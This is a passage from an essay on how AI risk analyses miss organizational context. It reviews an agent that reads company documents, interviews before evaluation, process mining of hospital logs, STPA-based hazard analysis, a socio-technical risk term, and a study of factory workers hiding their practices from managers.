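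An official report can also be wrong. Anyone who studied Robodebt in 2018 could have cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme worked properly. The Royal Commission later found that it did not, after obtaining more than 958,000 documents and hearing 115 witnesses.

The number of news stories about Minab makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose a claim starts with even odds and a source gets such claims right 80% of the time. One report raises the probability to 80%. Three independent reports that agree would raise it to about 98%, but three summaries of the same report leave it at 80%. The summaries by Erfan and Калинин both come from Bloomberg, and 凤凰网's very probably does too.

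The claims about outdated intelligence and misplaced trust in Maven are plausible and specific, but they remain unconfirmed until somebody publishes the evidence. The Pentagon's findings could show when staff last checked the target's entry, whether Maven displayed the entry's age, and who was supposed to notice it. The findings would still be the military's account of its own strike, so outsiders would need the underlying records to check them.

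## Trials: adding organizational context to the analysis

If the press reports about Minab are accurate, US analysts recorded the change at the school's site years before the strike, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The obvious remedy in such a case is to give the analysis the information it lacks. Adding categories to RiskLens and telling Bard to criticize its own model gave the software no facts about a particular organization. Other researchers have tried to supply such facts from company documents and computer logs, or have proposed methods that start with staff and managers.

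### A security agent that reads company documents

The problem of two hospitals sharing one description also occurs in computer security. *Organizational Context for the Enterprise Security Brain* (Yavin, Zadok and colleagues, 2026) describes two cloud storage folders with identical settings, which a program that has only those settings cannot tell apart. Both folders trigger a warning that the public can read them. One contains files for a website, so the warning is unimportant. The other contains payment records, but nothing on the public internet leads to it, and somebody has signed a document accepting the risk while a supplier needs temporary access.

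The researchers, who work for the company Sola Security, built a store of organizational facts for an AI agent to search. It has three kinds of record:

- A claim is a single meaning, such as "the platform team manages the production databases".
- An attestation records that one source made the claim, with the exact words, author, date, period of validity and position in the source.
- A context source is the document, ticket, web page or chat channel that the words came from.

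If three documents contain the same claim, the store records it once with three attestations, so deleting one document does not delete the claim. A claim becomes dormant when all its attestations have expired, and becomes active again if it reappears in a source. When two sources contradict each other, the store keeps both claims and shows the agent the conflict.

The software works out how strong a claim is each time the agent reads it:

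σ(c, t) = f(n, a, ρ, v)

For claim c at time t, n is the number of distinct sources, a is their authority, ρ is the date of the newest observation, and v indicates whether any attestation is still valid. The software calculates a by multiplying a weight for each source's type by a language model's rating of that source, then taking the highest result. Yavin and colleagues do not specify f, so they leave open how much each factor counts.

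In the invented hospital, authority scores could favor the less accurate source. Suppose a signed policy, with a weight of 1 and a rating of 1, says that radiologists open flagged scans at once. A night radiologist's chat message, with a weight of 0.3 and a rating of 0.5, says that they finish the current report first. The agent would see the conflict, but the policy would have an authority of 1 and the message only 0.15. The rating is supposed to account for first-hand knowledge, and organizations can change the weights, so a hospital could correct this if it realized that the people doing the work are often the better source.

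Yavin and colleagues first tested how well software could extract claims from six company documents. The software recovered 80% of the 1,355 claims that a group of language models had collectively found, and only 0.5% of the claims it extracted had no support in the source. The true share recovered may be lower, because the 1,355 exclude any claims that all the models missed. If a decision depends on three claims, and each independently has an 80% chance of being recovered, the chance of recovering all three is only 51%.

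The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, then answered 78 questions about a company's real computer systems. It could search both the store and live data.

| Question | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does this item still have the problem that a report describes? | 30 | Raised the conflict between report and live data in 97% of tasks |
| Does this item comply with a particular policy clause? | 32 | Scored 0.83 out of 1 |
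| Does this item match the architecture document? | 16 | Scored 0.86 out of 1 |

The test could not measure false alarms, because the report was out of date in all 30 tasks. An agent that always raised a conflict would have scored 100%, so the 97% is less impressive than it looks, though this agent did usually retrieve the right evidence. Suppose that 10 of a company's 100 recorded problems are out of date, and that the agent catches all 10 but also raises a false conflict for a fifth of the other 90. It would give 28 warnings, 18 of them wrong.

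The study also didn't test the system without the organizational facts, so it is unclear how much they helped. The nearest evidence is the group's earlier work on technical data, such as which accounts can use which machines. With that data organized in advance, their system scored 0.549 for coverage on 28 cloud investigations, compared with 0.340 for the general-purpose agent Claude Code. That is a reason to expect some benefit from better input, but the data did not include policies or accepted risks.

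The store can hold tickets and conversations, but the test used only formal documents. Informal working arrangements are more likely to appear in chat channels than in an audit report, so the most interesting sources for studying context blindness remain untested. The agent could also look up a computer's current settings directly, which is an unusual advantage. A hospital, for example, has no equivalent database of what its radiologists do.

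### Asking staff before testing starts

Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, propose that organizations find out what matters to their staff before choosing tests, a step they call context specification. Their example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees that wants to use AI to help hire rail operations controllers. The tool ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them.

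The evaluators begin with documents such as the organization chart, the supplier's description and emails about the purchase. A language model can help search them. The evaluators then interview human resources (HR) staff, hiring managers and senior leaders, and watch some HR staff use a mock-up. They turn each concern into something measurable. For example, a manager's question about whether the tool saves time or creates extra work becomes a question about productivity, and a worry that employees will lose skills becomes a question about over-reliance.

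The result is a short document called a Context Brief. For the rail operator, it notes the large number of applications, the time pressure and a growing habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates. It also describes how these could lead to a bad outcome, in which hurried staff accept the ranking, the chatbot's summary shapes their first impression, and the selection criteria may not favour people who are good at handling disruption on the railway. It then lists what nobody knows yet, including how often staff override the ranking and whether anyone records when they do.

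This last question shows why the preparation is useful. Suppose staff override 2% of the rankings. That could mean the rankings are excellent or that nobody is checking them. The operator could find out by having staff judge some applications before they see the tool's ranking. If they disagree with the tool on 20% of those but override only 2% in normal use, they are probably deferring to it, which a test of the tool alone would not show.

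The rail operator is hypothetical, and Holmes and colleagues had not tried the method in a real deployment, so the habit of trusting top-ranked candidates only illustrates what interviews might reveal. The researchers see automated searches and interviews as complementary, since incentives, informal workarounds and time pressure can usually be discovered only through direct contact with staff. They also warn that politics inside an organization can limit what people will say or agree to put in writing. A manager who chose the hiring tool, for instance, may not want it written down that staff accept its rankings without checking.

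### Inferring practice from logs

Process mining reconstructs how work happens from time-stamped computer records. Its supporters reasonably object that interviews often produce an idealized process that does not match reality (*Leveraging the process mining technique to optimize data preparation time*, 2025). Software can instead replay every recorded case against a model of the expected steps and pick out those with missing or extra steps. A company may have hundreds of thousands of cases, too many to check by hand.

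A program can also look for workarounds without knowing the correct procedure. Researchers tried this at University Medical Center Utrecht, in the Netherlands, with a week of records from the emergency department and a ward for patients with strokes and similar conditions. The program looked for nine patterns, such as unusually long stays, repeated entries and delays in logging measurements. For most patterns, it ranked cases by how many standard deviations they were from the average. One doctor from each department then examined the most unusual cases and recognized 11 kinds of workaround, seven in the emergency department and four on the ward.

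Some patients seemed to have spent more than three days in the emergency department, although patients there always leave within 24 hours. The doctor explained that nurses sometimes send patients home before completing every check the computer requires. Staff cannot discharge these patients in the computer until the entries are finished, so they list them as elsewhere in the hospital, with the note "Administrative", until somebody has time to finish them. Other patients had never been in the department, but staff had registered them there to get them a patient number because registering new patients at weekends was difficult anywhere else.

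The log showed that something odd had happened, but only the doctors could say what. Without them, an analyst might have reported that the hospital left patients waiting for three days. Even so, the method took much less of the doctors' time than a full set of interviews would have.

Ranking by unusualness can overlook common habits, which matters for context blindness. If a yes-or-no habit occurs in a share p of cases, each of those cases is √((1 − p) / p) standard deviations above the average. That is about 10 standard deviations for a habit found in 1% of cases, 1 for a habit found in half, and 0.3 for a habit found in 90%. In the invented hospital, radiologists nearly always finish the report first, so the program would treat this as normal and might flag the rare scan that somebody opened at once. Comparing opening times with a fixed limit would avoid the problem, but somebody would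 have to choose the limit.

The Utrecht researchers did not watch the work, so they could not count the workarounds missing from the log. Even an improved version of this kind of program cannot detect anything that leaves no log entry, such as a conversation in a corridor.

### Bringing managers into the analysis

An analyst with excellent logs can still leave out the people who set deadlines and budgets. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried to prevent this when they adapted STPA for AI systems. Their guideline, PHASE, defines the system to include how a company develops and uses a model.

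One of their diagrams, for an image generator, includes a product manager. Its control loop works like this:

1. A responsible-AI analyst, whose job is to prevent harm, sets safety requirements for the training data and gives them to the product manager.
2. The product manager passes them on to the data scientists, who prepare the data.
3. The data scientists should report back to the analyst on the result, but the diagram has no such link.

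The missing link suggests that nobody is checking the quality of the data, and the company might fix this by requiring someone's approval before it uses the data. Rismani and colleagues also trace a badly designed safety filter back to the launch date, which may leave the analyst no time to review the data and write requirements. Testing only the filter might show that it lets harmful images through, but not that the next filter is likely to have the same problem.

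The guideline also covers local rules that change how much power software has. For example, when a program warns of sepsis in a premature baby, the doctor normally decides how to respond. But if a hospital makes the program's use compulsory, Rismani and colleagues treat the program as a controller of the doctor's decisions, so two hospitals with the same software could need different diagrams.

STPA depends heavily on the analyst, who can leave managers out. It takes time and expertise, and its language of control and feedback doesn't suit informal cooperation. Rismani and colleagues checked the hazards they identified against published research and with experts. They also compared STPA with FMEA for image generators and concluded that STPA is more structured and covers hazards that come from context, such as how a company organizes development. Neither the checks nor the comparison shows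 how often such hazards lead to harm in practice. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) recommends STPA to developers of the most advanced models, partly because it covers organizational and human factors. Mylius draws the system boundary around the whole company.

Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *The Missing Variable*, try to include the organization in the risk score itself. The usual formula describes risk as a set of scenarios (s), each with a likelihood (f) and consequences (c). They add a term for socio-technical alignment, or STA, which represents how well the AI system, its operators and the organization work together:

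R = STA × {⟨s, f, c⟩}

STA ranges from just above 0 to 2. A value of 1 leaves the risk unchanged, a lower value reduces it and a higher value increases it. The value depends on three parts: technical (such as whether the system's limits are clear), human (such as operators' competence and trust) and organizational (such as safety culture and training). All three have to be good for STA to fall below 1.

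Flehmig and colleagues use the example of a station that fuels ships with liquid hydrogen. An AI system predicts whether leaking hydrogen will reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds, so that operators can act before an automatic shutdown. Engineers then consider adding two safeguards, one that monitors the AI system and one that checks its input. The usual formula tends to give a lower risk with them, because the AI system will miss fewer leaks. The researchers point out that the safeguards also make the operators' job more complicated and may give them conflicting information.

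They give no numbers for this, but an invented example shows how the term could work. Suppose the safeguards halve the expected accidents from 4 to 2 in 10,000 operations but confuse untrained operators, which raises STA from 0.9 to 1.8. If the multiplication sign means ordinary multiplication, the adjusted figure is 3.6 with or without the safeguards.

The range seems too narrow, though. The maximum is 2, so even the worst organization can only double the risk, whereas the average wait for a flagged scan differed tenfold between the two invented hospitals. The term could also count the organization twice if the likelihoods already come from sites with poor training. Flehmig and colleagues acknowledge that they have not formally validated the term and that researchers still need to develop ways to measure it. An analyst who has never visited the site would have little basis for choosing any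 value and might enter 1.

### Results for the five ways a hazard escapes

These trials and proposals do more for some kinds of missed hazard than for others.

| How the hazard escapes | What researchers achieved | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded practice | Logs led doctors to 11 kinds of workaround | How many workarounds the logs missed |
| Distorted record | An agent noticed outdated reports by checking live data | False alarms, and records that people have tidied |
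| Later adaptation | Nothing directly, because nobody followed staff from before a launch until after it | Whether repeated analysis would catch a change in time |
| Boundary exclusion | A diagram linked a manager and a launch date to a hazard | Whether organizations would let analysts examine such things |
| Unheeded finding | Nothing | Whether anybody acts on the results |

A store like the one Yavin and colleagues built might help with findings that nobody acted on, because it could show an old warning, with its author and date, whenever someone analysed the same system. The air traffic controllers' proposals to move Route 4 would have been good candidates. But the store also holds signed risk acceptances, which an agent may treat as a reason to rate a problem as less severe. Before the Challenger accident, engineers formally accepted one anomaly after another, and an agent that had read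 their paperwork might have concluded that the organization had the problem under control.

### What staff hide when someone is watching

More monitoring can leave analysts with less accurate information. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a huge mobile phone factory in southern China, where managers could see across the floor and whiteboards showed each line's output. Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the assembly lines, and only three senior managers knew they were researchers. In their first month, the students collected about 800 hours of observations.

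Co-workers taught the students quicker ways to do their tasks, and how to switch to the official way when a manager approached. The suggestion boxes on every line were empty. One line had 17 people at 13 stations that were supposed to have one person each. Before visitors arrived, the extra workers on some lines had to leave. One student noticed that a worker always wrote 240 on the board as the hourly output without looking at the computer. The workers explained that managers complained when they missed an hourly target, and that they always reached the daily total anyway.

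Someone who analysed the whiteboards would have seen a perfectly regular factory. The daily totals may well have been accurate while the hourly figures were not, so comparing the two would have revealed nothing wrong. Bernstein later tested the effect of privacy and found that a curtain between workers and managers raised productivity by 10 to 15 percent, according to the Los Angeles news site LAist.

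Most of the hidden methods made the work faster, and workers said the methods caused no problems with quality or safety, so this is evidence about concealment more than about hazards. It also comes from one company, where coloured hats made it easy to see managers coming. Workers get no such warning from computer logs, but they can still adapt to them. A radiologist who knows that managers track opening times could open each flagged scan immediately and then go back to the previous report, which would improve the logged times without shortening the patient's wait.

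Privacy is harder to protect in a small team. Bernstein's site had 65,000 employees, so he could remove names from the observations with little risk that managers would work out who had said what. In Utrecht, the researchers replaced names with random codes and excluded patients who had objected to the use of their data. A code would do little to protect the privacy of the only radiologist on a night shift, because any manager could identify them from the rota. An outside body could keep the detailed log and give managers only monthly averages, but these might hide one very bad night.

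Old records are another problem. Holmes and colleagues cite reviews that found AI documentation to be often incomplete, inaccurate or out of date, partly because staff have neither the time nor the incentive to maintain it. Expiry dates help only if documents have them. Without one, the outdated protocol on the Dutch orthopaedic ward would still count as valid in a store of claims.

Someone also has to decide which records the analysis may use. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay observes that AI rules mostly leave this decision to the companies that develop and deploy the systems. It cites the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argues that company routines can filter out the risk information that regulators want. The essay recommends letting outsiders with relevant expertise help decide where and how to reduce risks. In the invented hospital, a patients' representative could have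 the right to ask for the night rota. But staff might then be less willing to talk if they did not know who would read their answers.

### The case for automation

Despite these problems, software has two advantages over workshops. The first is how much it can read. *Process mining applications in healthcare*, a 2025 review, describes the view from event logs as more comprehensive than the limited one from meetings, interviews and direct observation. A program can read a year of records overnight, including records from weekends and night shifts, when researchers are least likely to be there.

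The second advantage is that software can easily repeat the analysis every week, which matters most for later adaptations. Suppose that emergency doctors in the invented hospital telephoned the radiologist 20 times a week before the CT tool arrived, but only 10 times a week once they trust it. If calls arrive at random, the difference between one week from each period has a standard deviation of √30, or about 5.5, so a drop of 10 might be chance. Over four weeks, the totals would be 80 and 40, and the standard deviation of the difference would be about 11, so chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A program that reads the telephone log could therefore detect the change about a month after it happened, while an annual review might miss it for most of a year.

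Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A program that makes 20 comparisons a week makes 1,040 a year, and if each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, someone will have to investigate about ten false alarms a year. A hospital can manage that if it has assigned someone to do it. The program would also have to include telephone calls in its comparisons, which is unlikely unless an emergency doctor or a radiologist has mentioned that the calls matter.
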